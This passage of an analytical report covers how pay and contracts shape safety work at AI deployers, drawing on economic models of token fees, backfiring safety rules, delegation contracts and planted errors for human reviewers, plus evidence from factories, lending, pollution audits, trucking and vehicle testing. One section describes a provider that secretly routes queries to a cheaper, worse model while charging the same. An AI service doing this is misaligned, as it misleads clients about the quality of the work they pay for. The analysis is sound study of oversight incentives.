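The form of the fee affects how much the provider can recover. Tsoy compares a fee per token with a subscription, in which the firm pays the computing cost of each token plus a fixed sum (unlike the retailer's flat monthly payment to Pellworth). A token fee raises the firm's cost per unit and loses it sales to its rivals, so each dollar of the fee costs the firm more than a dollar, about $1.17 in the five-firm example. The provider therefore can't charge as much as it could with a subscription, and it earns less from making the model safer.

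The provider therefore invests more under subscriptions. Suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, and 10,000 of the provider's examples help a firm as much as 100 of its own. As long as the firms still buy some data themselves, the provider collects 25% of the amount that would be best for the industry if it charges subscriptions, and 18% if it charges token fees.

However, total safety would be the same under both fees in this example, because each firm adds to what the provider supplies until the total reaches k_m. The fee changes who pays for the data, and how often firms pay separately for examples that the provider could have collected once for all of them. Subscriptions raise the total only if the provider supplies so much that the firms stop buying data. A provider that switched from token fees to subscriptions might therefore do more safety work itself without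 making its customers' products any safer.

### When a safety rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a supplier and a deployer that share revenue in agreed proportions. The supplier, or "generalist", such as a laboratory, builds a model, and the deployer, or "specialist", then adapts it for a field such as law or health care. Each firm can invest in performance and safety, and both kinds of investment raise revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either firm or for both.

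A simple example with only safety shows how such a rule can backfire. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $100,000, which the two firms split equally. Adding x units costs a firm x² times $100,000. Each firm gets half the revenue from its own work but bears the whole cost, so it adds only 0.25 units, although 0.5 would be best for both firms together.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
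| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18,750 | $18,750 |
| Finished product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | $22,500 | $2,250 |
| Generalist must reach 0.40, finished product 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The rule in the second row makes the product less safe than it would be without the rule, because it requires slightly less safety than the market already delivers. The generalist knows that the specialist must bring the product's safety up to 0.45 whatever the generalist does, so it stops investing, saves its costs and keeps its half of the revenue. The specialist does all the work for a much smaller profit.

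Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule will backfire if costs are quadratic, as in this example, and the firms would invest in both safety and performance without any rule. The proof also covers cases where work on safety makes work on performance somewhat more expensive. A rule that applies only to the generalist does not backfire.

The third row shows the more hopeful result, in which a well-chosen pair of rules makes the product safer and both firms richer because each can invest without worrying that the other will free-ride on its work. In principle, the firms could write the same terms into a contract if each could check the other's work.

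Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and leaving out competition and bargaining. Bargaining probably matters a lot. Under a fixed revenue share, the generalist gains nothing by saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the provider invests, so the provider can charge for what it saves the firms. A stricter rule for the firms then increases the savings it can charge for. A laboratory paid a fixed share of its deployers' sales therefore has more reason to leave safety work to them.

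### Cheap computing in a race

The laboratory, or the cloud company between it and the deployer, can also support a firm with cheaper computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine how such discounts affect safety when firms race to develop a dangerous technology. They note that cloud companies regularly give favoured AI developers special prices.

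In the model, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The better it performs relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win a fixed prize. More safety makes a disaster less likely, and a disaster cancels the prize and imposes a loss on every firm. Safety can also become harder to achieve as performance improves.

When the firms are identical, cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, because firms buy more of it for both safety and performance. In one version of the model, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and buying more for both improves safety only if each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by less than 1%. For example, if a firm doubles both amounts, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19% when each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by 0.5%, but worsen by about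 16% when each gain lowers safety by 1.5%.

A small discount for a single firm may only intensify the race and make disaster more likely. A very large discount puts the firm so far ahead that it no longer needs to hurry and can spend heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. That result depends on the prize being fixed. If the firm earned more from every gain in performance, it would have a reason to keep pursuing performance even without a serious rival.

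Giving the discount to the more careful firm can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find many cases in which it is safer to support the less careful firm, the one that would lose less in a disaster. Supporting the more careful firm leads its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful firm may not be able to make up for that. When the less careful firm gets the discount instead, it feels less pressure to cut corners, and its more careful rival would cut few anyway.

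Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many sets of numbers and kept the claims that held in every case they tried, so these results are not proven. A race for a single prize also describes laboratories better than it describes forty-employee firms selling customer-service software, because many deployers can do well at once. Where deployers compete for a few very large contracts, cheap tokens might have a similar effect if more ambitious uses are also harder to make safe.

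### What per-token billing rewards

The economic models so far leave out a problem for clients of AI services, who usually can't see which AI model produced an answer or how much work went into it. The firm that runs the AI model chooses both, and its choice depends on how it earns money.

Pellworth's 30% markup already rewards it for wasting tokens, and can also reward it for using a worse model. An ordinary conversation costs Pellworth ten cents on a frontier model, and it charges thirteen. If a smaller model could handle the conversation for two cents, and Pellworth quietly switched to it while still charging thirteen, its margin would rise from three cents to eleven. Billing by the token thus encourages the firm to use too many tokens on easy questions and, if nobody can check, to give hard ones to a model that isn't good enough for them. For example, a shopper asking about a recalled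 heater might get a long, incorrect answer.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, add that subscriptions have the opposite fault of rewarding cheaper, poorer work. They cite complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse at complex engineering work. Its creator traced the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort level to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read this as a sign that providers trade quality against cost. The episode fits their argument, but the changes also made the tool faster, so it is weak evidence that the motive was to cut costs.

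In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) propose paying for results, with the client giving the firm that runs the model a fixed share of the output's value. They work out how this contract would affect the firm's two hidden choices, which of two models to run and how many tokens to use. More tokens improve the answer with diminishing returns, up to a ceiling that is higher for the better, more expensive model.

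At a very low share, the firm does nothing. As the share rises, it starts using the cheap model and gradually gives it more tokens. At the switching threshold, the better model becomes more profitable and the firm switches to it all at once. A client that pays slightly less than the threshold saves almost nothing and gets a much worse product.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six small, freely available models on two sets of test questions, one in mathematics (MATH) and one covering many subjects (MMLU-Pro). For a pair of Llama models on MATH, they put the threshold at a share of about 37%, where their fitted curves show accuracy jumping from about 47% to about 70%. If the client could choose the better model, it would do best to pay about 23%, since that would buy enough tokens. But the firm would run the smaller model at 23%, so the client has to pay about 37% to get the better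 one.

Simple learning programs then played the firm's part without being told the theory. After 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, the program for the Llama pair switched at a share of about 41%. Across the pairs, the learned thresholds were typically within 10–15% of the predicted ones. A program playing the client also learned to offer a share close to the theoretical best.

The tests show that the theory describes a profit-seeking program well, at least when the models' costs and abilities are known, but they don't show how real deployers behave. The researchers chose most of the token prices so that a switch would occur, and the contract assumes that checking an answer costs nothing. That is nearly true of a mathematics problem with a known solution, but few questions about furniture deliveries have a known answer to check against.

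Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, drop the assumption that checking is free. Their client first looks at a cheap but unreliable signal, such as the length of an answer, and then decides whether to pay for a proper inspection. The contract aims to make it worthwhile for the provider to run its best model while limiting what the client spends on checks.

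They tested the idea on records from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. Under the best contract, the client inspected only answers of up to 250 characters and paid 47 cents for each one that beat the reference. It paid 3 cents for each longer answer without inspecting it. GPT-4o was then the provider's most profitable choice, and the client gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection. The gain depends on the assumption that an answer better than the reference is worth $2 to the client.

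A second experiment used 500 software bugs from SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. The client ran two tests on the provider's code and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the client did best to buy them after the code passed both initial tests. As their cost rose, it did better to buy them only after the code failed both, and eventually not to buy them at all.

These are calculations on existing data, and no provider changed its behaviour in response to a contract. In theory, the cost of inspection can also wipe out the client's gain. Suppose a good model costs the provider $1 to run and is worth $2 to the client, but the client can learn which model ran only through a $1 inspection. The client must pay $1 for the model and $1 for the inspection, so it gains nothing from a deal that would have been worth $1 if the provider could be trusted. With many possible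 models and related checks, there is sometimes no known practical way to find even a roughly optimal contract.

Paying for results can therefore improve the choice of model if the client can measure results at a reasonable cost. But the results in these papers are correct answers, preferred answers and working code. If a dangerous answer reduces the firm's pay no more than an ordinary mistake does, the contract gives the firm no extra reason to prevent it.

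### Checking an AI that is rarely wrong

Much of a deployer's safety work consists of people checking what the AI has done. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying people to check carefully can become far more expensive as models improve. It builds on work by Bastani and Cachon (2025), who called the problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is then correct with probability

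1 − p + p·q(e)

The employer can't see effort, so it pays a bonus R for every correct answer. If the reviewer tries harder, only the last term changes, and p makes it small. Nearly all the bonuses come from answers that the AI got right by itself. The reviewer adds effort until the last bit costs as much as it earns, which happens when R·p·q′(e) = c′(e), where c(e) is the cost of effort and the marks denote the effect of a little more effort. The bonus needed for a given effort is therefore

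R = c′(e)/(p·q′(e))

For a given effort, everything on the right except p is fixed, so R is proportional to 1/p. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus must be ten times as large.

Suppose that q(e) = e for Pellworth's reviewers, and that effort costs a reviewer the equivalent of 5e² cents per conversation. The firm wants them to catch half of all errors. If the assistant errs in 10% of conversations, the bonus must be 50 cents per correct conversation, or about $47,500 a month for 100,000 conversations. If it errs in 1%, the bonus must be $5, and the monthly bill is nearly $500,000. In both cases, the effort costs the reviewers the equivalent of only $1,250 a month. No firm would pay such bonuses, so in practice the reviewers would skim.

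More sophisticated bonuses don't eliminate the problem. Yin and colleagues consider any payment that depends on which answers were correct, including bonuses for a high average, random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers. If reviewers are indifferent to risk, the cost of sustaining a given effort must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. This minimum doubles, rather than rising tenfold, when errors fall from 10% to 1%, but it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

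The result assumes that pay can't be negative. If Pellworth could fine reviewers $5 for each missed error, they would have the same reason to be careful, and the fines would total only $2,500 a month at a 1% error rate. But few people would take the job on those terms without a higher basic wage, and a reviewer who missed something seriously harmful could not pay for the damage.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer gives the reviewer some wrong AI answers, called sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer catches. Because the reviewer can't tell in advance which answers are planted, they have a reason to read every answer carefully. This incentive depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them.

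If Pellworth planted errors in 5% of the transcripts and paid $1 for each one caught, its reviewers would again choose to catch half of all errors. The bonuses would cost about $2,500 a month, whether the assistant erred in 10% of conversations or 1%. Pellworth would also have to pay someone to prepare 5,000 convincing mistakes a month.

The evidence for the remedy comes from data labelling, in which people correct labels that an AI has suggested. Yin and colleagues combined planted errors with a method for choosing which items to send to people. In their experiments, this balanced cost and error better than standard selection methods or planted errors alone. The result may not carry over to deployers, because a wrong label usually shifts an average only a little, while a deployer's reviewers are looking for a single answer that could injure someone.

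The method also depends on planted errors that look like real ones. Mistakes that people have already corrected are realistic, but a good model may not make many. An employer can invent as many others as it likes, but reviewers may learn to recognise them, and they can't include kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Planting also works better in some tasks than in others. Pellworth can add a false answer to a transcript that a reviewer reads the next day, but it can't falsely tell a shopper that her heater is safe in order to see whether anyone steps in.

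The retailer may have to insist on such a scheme, because under outcome pay Pellworth loses a fee for every extra intervention by an alert reviewer.

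## Experiments that changed pay and measured what happened to unpaid quality

The multitask model predicts that paying for quantity will lower unpaid quality when the two compete for effort. This is hard to test because the researcher needs a measure of quality that the employer lacks and the workers don't know about. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, obtained such a measure at five factories in Fujian, China. Between 2009 and 2012 they studied 126 workers who did jobs such as packing wall clocks, wedging parts into clock mechanisms and assembling alarm devices. The factories recorded how much each worker produced. They inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made the inspected items, so workers faced little risk of being penalised for careless work.

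The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced it to its maker. After a few hours of ordinary work, half the workers in a session received a letter offering them a bonus for the next six to eight hours, usually a working day. In one clock factory, where workers averaged about 600 units an hour, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The two halves then swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker's results with and without the bonus offer. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

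Hong and colleagues report changes in logarithms, which understate large increases. In ordinary percentages, workers produced about 18% more per hour under the bonus than after the thank-you letter. Most of that increase came from workers on a fixed hourly wage, whose output rose by about a third. The quality of their work also got worse. Inspectors counted defects as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, and these workers averaged 1.9% in ordinary hours, 2.4% after the thank-you letter and 3.2% under the bonus.

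It is hard to say exactly how much the bonus raised defects. The raw averages suggest an increase of about a third compared with the letter, but they mix different factories and shifts. The regression, which compares each worker with herself, suggests that defects more than doubled. However, about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record. They report that the results hold for other choices of that number, but the regression's percentages still shouldn't be taken literally.

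The thank-you letter alone raised output by about 10%, with no clear effect on defects in the regression, so the workers seem to have been able to work somewhat faster without becoming careless. Even under the bonus, the gain in output was larger than the loss from defects, so the factories may well have gained overall. But a badly packed clock costs little to replace, and the same trade-off would look much worse if some of the defects were wrong answers about recalled gas heaters.

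Some of the factories already paid piece rates, a set amount for each unit. Workers there increased output by only about 4% under the bonus, and their defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suspect that these workers were already close to their limits. If so, an extra commission would change little at a deployer already paid by volume, while a move from a fixed fee to volume pay could change a lot. But the factories had chosen the form of base pay themselves, and the piece-rate workers did different jobs, with a normal defect rate about one-fourteenth of the others', so the difference in jobs could explain the contrast.

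Bonuses for quantity also seem to do less harm when someone can see the quality. Hong and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where managers could observe quality and a quantity bonus did it no detectable harm. They advise employers who can't pay for every part of a job to at least monitor the unpaid parts, and perhaps publish how workers do on them. Pellworth's reviewers are like the clock packers because the retailer can't see how closely they read.

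### A bonus the employer is free to withhold

Sometimes a client can see poor quality but can't prove it in court. *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment that recreated this situation with students in Munich. Half played employers and half played workers. Each student had a different, anonymous partner in each of ten rounds, which produced 330 contract offers.

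The worker chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the employer's gross profit was ten times the product of the two efforts. Full effort on both tasks earned the employer 1,000 and cost the worker 150, which left 850 for the pair to divide. An effort of 9 on one task and 1 on the other earned the employer 90 and cost the worker 50, which left 40.

The employer saw both efforts but could write only the first into a contract. The employer could offer a piece rate, which was a fixed wage plus a payment for each unit of effort on the first task, or a fixed wage with a promised bonus that the employer could later refuse to pay. If everyone were selfish, the piece rate would be the better choice. It would get 9 units of effort on the first task, while no employer would pay the bonus and so no worker would work for it.

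As the theory predicts, almost all the students on piece rates ignored the second task. The bonus contracts did far better than the theory predicts. Many workers put high effort into both tasks, many employers rewarded them well, and most employers came to prefer these contracts. However, a significant fraction of workers still did the minimum.

Paying generously in advance worked less well. Some employers combined a piece rate with a high fixed wage, and on average this lost them money. In a companion experiment with only one task, Fehr and Schmidt found that a generous fixed wage with no prospect of a bonus performed very poorly. These results suggest that a client may not protect safety work by simply switching to a flat fee. In the multitask model, flat pay is the best choice when the agent already cares enough about the unpaid task, but a student who will never meet her employer again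 may not care about it at all.

In the laboratory, "effort" was a number with a price, and the employer could see it exactly. A retailer can't reward careful review that it never sees. But Pellworth and the retailer deal with each other every month, and Fehr and Schmidt expect repeated dealings to make voluntary bonuses easier to sustain.

### Loan officers and the risks they approve

Screening borrowers resembles safety work more than packing clocks does. A loan officer looks for reasons to refuse, earns nothing for refusing if pay depends on loan volume, and may not learn for months that a decision was bad.

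A large American commercial bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) compared the change in these officers' lending with the change among colleagues who stayed on salary. Volume pay increased the number of new loans by 31%, their size by 15%, and their default rate by 24%. Together, the increases in the number of loans and the default rate imply about 62% more loans in default.

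On paper, the approved loans looked no riskier than before. The officers had begun to give more weight to hard information (facts that fit on a form, such as a firm's accounts) and presumably less to soft information, such as an impression of whether the owner knows the business. The bank's statistical model no longer predicted defaults. Safety indicators could fail in the same way after a client changes a deployer's pay. A test score that predicted few incidents while Pellworth worked for a flat fee might predict very little once Pellworth earned money for each settled conversation.

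In an earlier version, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), Agarwal and Ben-David traced the bad loans to lax approval and aggressive loan terms. Loans made at the end of the month were more likely to perform poorly, as one would expect if officers were rushing to add to that month's total.

Some of the extra defaults may have come from a change in who applied. The bank wanted its officers to look for new business, and they did attract new applications. Those applicants may have been riskier in ways the forms didn't capture, so even a careful officer might have seen more defaults. The method also assumes that the two groups of officers would otherwise have changed in the same way.

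In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) ran randomised experiments with commercial bank loan officers who assessed small-business loans in an emerging market. They could separate the officers' judgement from the quality of the applicants. They compared three forms of pay. The first rewarded officers for making loans, the second rewarded them for making loans that later performed well, and the third, which the researchers call high-powered, also penalised them for loans that defaulted.

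Under high-powered pay, the officers screened applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. This fits the multitask model's exception that strong incentives are safe if the agent also bears the harm. But Cole and colleagues found that the benefit shrank when the officers' pay was delayed or when limited liability protected them from losses. Both conditions are probably common among AI deployers, since serious faults can take a long time to appear and a small firm can't pay for much damage.

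Cole and colleagues also report that loan officers under permissive incentives rated the same loans as significantly less risky than officers whose pay depended on how the loans performed. The officers were trained professionals, many with years of experience. Those who were more averse to risk, less optimistic or less overconfident responded to the incentives much as the others did, so it may not be enough for Pellworth to hire cautious people. If its staff earn more when a project goes ahead, the retailer should be wary of their written risk assessments as well as their testing.

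### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies in the Indian state of Gujarat paid the auditors who judged their pollution, which created the same conflict of interest that firms have when they test AI for laboratories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of the plants.

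Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the regulator. On paper, an audit firm couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

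Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. Most of the plants were textile factories, where a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the plants in the reformed group, it changed four things:

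1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

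Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the results. In the first two rows, which cover airborne particles, a reading is "just under the limit" if it is between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
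| Back-checked particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

(A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.)

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently saved money by writing down a number just inside the limit, even for clean plants, instead of measuring properly. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, though the auditors' readings still bunched below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

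Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. Better auditors replacing worse ones therefore can't explain the whole result. The extra income can't either, because if it had made a firm honest, the firm would have been honest at all its plants.

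About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants directly. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which stayed over the limit.

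The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from accurate reports than other plants did. An accurate test of an AI system might similarly change little if the laboratory or client can ignore it without consequence.

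The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues defend the uncapped figure because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

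### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of assigning auditors, paying them centrally, raising the fee and back-checking their work. Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time, at the beginning of the second year. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year. When the bonus began, it rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants, which suggests that auditors became more truthful. But there was no group of reformed plants without the bonus, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed.

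The back-checks may also have mattered by themselves. In the final season, audit firms that had recently had a back-check at an ordinary plant went on to report more accurately at such plants. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative. It fits the idea that auditors had assumed nobody would check the ordinary plants and then changed their minds.

The higher fee probably did little to reward honesty directly. It was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, which for the average auditor covered most of the estimated 26,000 rupees that proper measurement added to costs. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money instead of spending it on proper measurement.

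Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts also depended on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with occasional back-checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, the auditors would still have had to skimp on measurements. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and a cheaper package might have done nearly as well. The full package might work less well over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

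### Applying the results to AI deployers

None of these five experiments involved AI. I have not checked whether any experiment in 2025 or 2026 varied the pay of people who deploy or supervise AI.

The older experiments give good evidence that pay can change unpaid quality. In Fujian, the researchers randomly assigned the order of the bonus and the thank-you letter, and in Cole and colleagues' experiments, loan officers judged the same loans differently under different pay. Careless people choosing jobs with volume pay are therefore unlikely to explain the results. The Gujarat experiment gives equally strong evidence for the effect of its package of reforms, but weaker evidence for the effect of pay alone.

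The size of the effect at Pellworth is much harder to predict from these experiments. Even within the Fujian experiment, it ranged from no detectable change in defects to a rise of a third or more. The workers, students and loan officers also could divide only their own time and attention, but Pellworth can hire another reviewer, which would weaken the effect, or its managers can press everyone to work faster, which could strengthen it.

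Rare and severe harm is even harder to study with experiments. Suppose researchers ran a two-year trial to test whether a change in pay made serious incidents more common at deployers. With the incident rates from the Pellworth example (one month in 200 for a careful firm, one in 50 for a careless one), they would need about 36 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the change in pay raised incidents by only 24%, as volume pay did for loan defaults, they would need about 2,500 firms in each group. They would need about 1,800 in each group if volume pay quadrupled the risk of a disaster that a careful firm could expect once in 10,000 months.

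Researchers would therefore probably have to measure care directly, as the secret inspectors did in Fujian. They could plant errors at a few dozen deployers, as Yin and colleagues did in data labelling, vary the pay, and count how many errors the reviewers caught. The experiment would be feasible, though planted errors might still not resemble real ones.

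## Records from industries that pay contractors by volume

Other trades have paid by volume for decades, so their records include rare disasters that a two-year trial at a few dozen deployers would probably miss. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody assigned the pay at random. For example, a trucking company that pays its drivers well may also maintain its brakes better. Two of the five cases below, trucking and retail banking, concern a company's own employees rather than outside contractors.

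### Truck drivers paid by the mile

American long-haul truck drivers commonly earn a set amount per mile, and often earn nothing while they wait at a loading dock or inspect the truck. At 50 cents a mile and 55 miles an hour, a driver makes $27.50 for each hour on the road. If a warehouse keeps him waiting for two hours, he has to drive another 110 miles to make up the $55. A half-hour brake inspection costs him nearly $14 in lost pay.

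In the multitask model, raising the rate per mile should make this worse, because the driver then loses more pay for each unpaid half-hour. But crashes fell at one large trucking firm after it raised pay by an average of 39.1% on 25 February 1997. In *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006) found that drivers who had worked there under the old rates and stayed on had fewer crashes under the new ones, even after allowing for experience and working conditions. They also found that drivers became less likely to leave, which reduced crashes only by keeping older, more experienced people.

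The size of the effect is hard to determine. Overdrive's *Safety's Price*, a trade-press article, gives early figures from Belzer's work with the trucking company J.B. Hunt. A raise of more than ten cents a mile lowered the probability of a crash by 2%, while a 10% increase in base pay could lower it by as much as 34%. These figures may differ partly because different levels of base pay attract different drivers. A before-and-after comparison at one firm also includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as newer trucks or easier routes.

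Later studies compare many drivers or firms. According to Land Line's *Higher truck driver pay linked to fewer crashes*, Belzer found that 1% higher pay was associated with 1% fewer crashes among carriers working within a single state. *Truck Driver Relative Pay and Motor Carrier Safety Performance* (Ryley and Belzer, 2024) found fewer crashes at carriers in areas where drivers earn a lot compared with local households. The most likely alternative explanation is that companies able to pay well also spend more on training and maintenance.

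These results mostly concern how much drivers earn, rather than how their pay is calculated. A driver whose rate rises from 50 to 70 cents a mile still earns nothing for inspecting his brakes, but he has a better job to lose and can more easily afford to stop when he is tired. So the raise can make him safer even if being paid by the mile makes him less safe than an hourly wage would.

Ryley and Belzer (2023), in *Compensation and Crash Incidence*, come closer to separating the level of pay from its form. They found that better benefits, such as health insurance, were associated with fewer crashes. Higher mileage rates were associated with fewer crashes at some carriers and more at others, depending on the carrier's starting pay. They suggest that drivers with a lot of unpaid work may get a slightly higher rate that makes up for only part of the lost time, so a high rate could be a sign of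 long unpaid hours. This explanation fits the multitask model, but it is an interpretation of mixed results. A better test would compare drivers with the same weekly income, some paid by the mile and others by the hour.

If Pellworth is skimping on review, the retailer should find out whether the firm is short of money or is responding to how it is paid. Raising the fee from 40 to 50 cents per settled conversation might help a struggling firm hire a reviewer, but it would also cost the firm more each time that reviewer intervened.

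### Mortgages that the lender sells on

A bank that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying, but a lender that soon sells the mortgage earns money from making the loan and passes on much of the later loss. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold large numbers of mortgages to be pooled and turned into securities (securitisation). Economists wanted to know whether this had made lenders careless about whom they lent to.

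Lenders might choose to sell their worst loans, so comparing sold loans with kept ones would not settle the question. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) instead used a rule of thumb about credit scores. They argued that investors were more willing to buy a loan if the borrower scored at least 620 on the FICO scale, where a higher score means a lower risk of default. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, but a lender could more easily sell the loan to the borrower at 621.

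If 10% of borrowers with a credit score of 619 default, slightly fewer than 10% should default at 621, because risk falls gradually as the score rises. If 12% default instead, something other than the score must have changed at 620. Keys and colleagues found a jump of this kind in subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) and concluded that lenders had screened applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. The jump appeared only where a lender could, with effort, learn something about the borrower that was not on the application form.

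Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at a score of 620 but dispute the reason. They trace the cutoff to guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies, gave to lenders. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* cites 1990s research by the two companies that found about half of defaults involved borrowers below 620. A lender might therefore investigate applicants below that score more thoroughly, whether or not it planned to sell the loan. It would turn away some bad risks at 619 that it would have accepted at 621, producing the same jump in defaults.

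If the cutoff came from investors, lenders that keep their loans should have little use for it. Bubb and Kaufman examined data on nearly 60% of active American home mortgages and found that lenders that sold few loans used the cutoff at least as much as those that sold many. Lenders also changed their screening at cutoffs where the chance of selling a loan stayed the same.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis wrongly combined loans sold to private investors with loans sold to the government-sponsored companies. They also argued that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation, as Bubb and Kaufman (2011) recount. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then compared securitised loans with loans banks had kept, and again found that securitisation affected screening, but only for subprime loans with little documentation.

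The jump at 620 is therefore weak evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. Bubb and Kaufman's results don't show that selling loans was harmless, since lenders could have become less careful at every score without causing a jump at 620. The loan-officer experiments are better evidence that pay can weaken screening, although they tested the pay of individual officers, not the effect of selling loans.

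### Garages that compete to pass cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. A garage has a reason to be lenient even if it earns the same fee for a pass as for a fail, because car owners choose where to go and may come back for repairs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, put the value of this later business at thousands of dollars a year. They analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

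Another possible explanation is that areas with many garages have cleaner cars. To address this, Bennett and colleagues compared cars subject to two different tests. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which mechanics could manipulate by making temporary alterations or testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's. From 2004, newer cars had a test that relied on the car's own computer and was harder to cheat. Competition increased leniency significantly more for cars with the tailpipe test. Differences in upkeep could explain this only if they changed sharply between cars built in 1995 and those built in 1996.

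Leniency increased with each additional competitor up to the sixth. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. A young AI testing firm with one or two clients may be in a similar position to a new garage.

Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* provides further evidence of manipulation. When a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A change that large on the day a rule takes effect suggests that inspectors were adjusting the results, though owners might have repaired some of the cars in advance.

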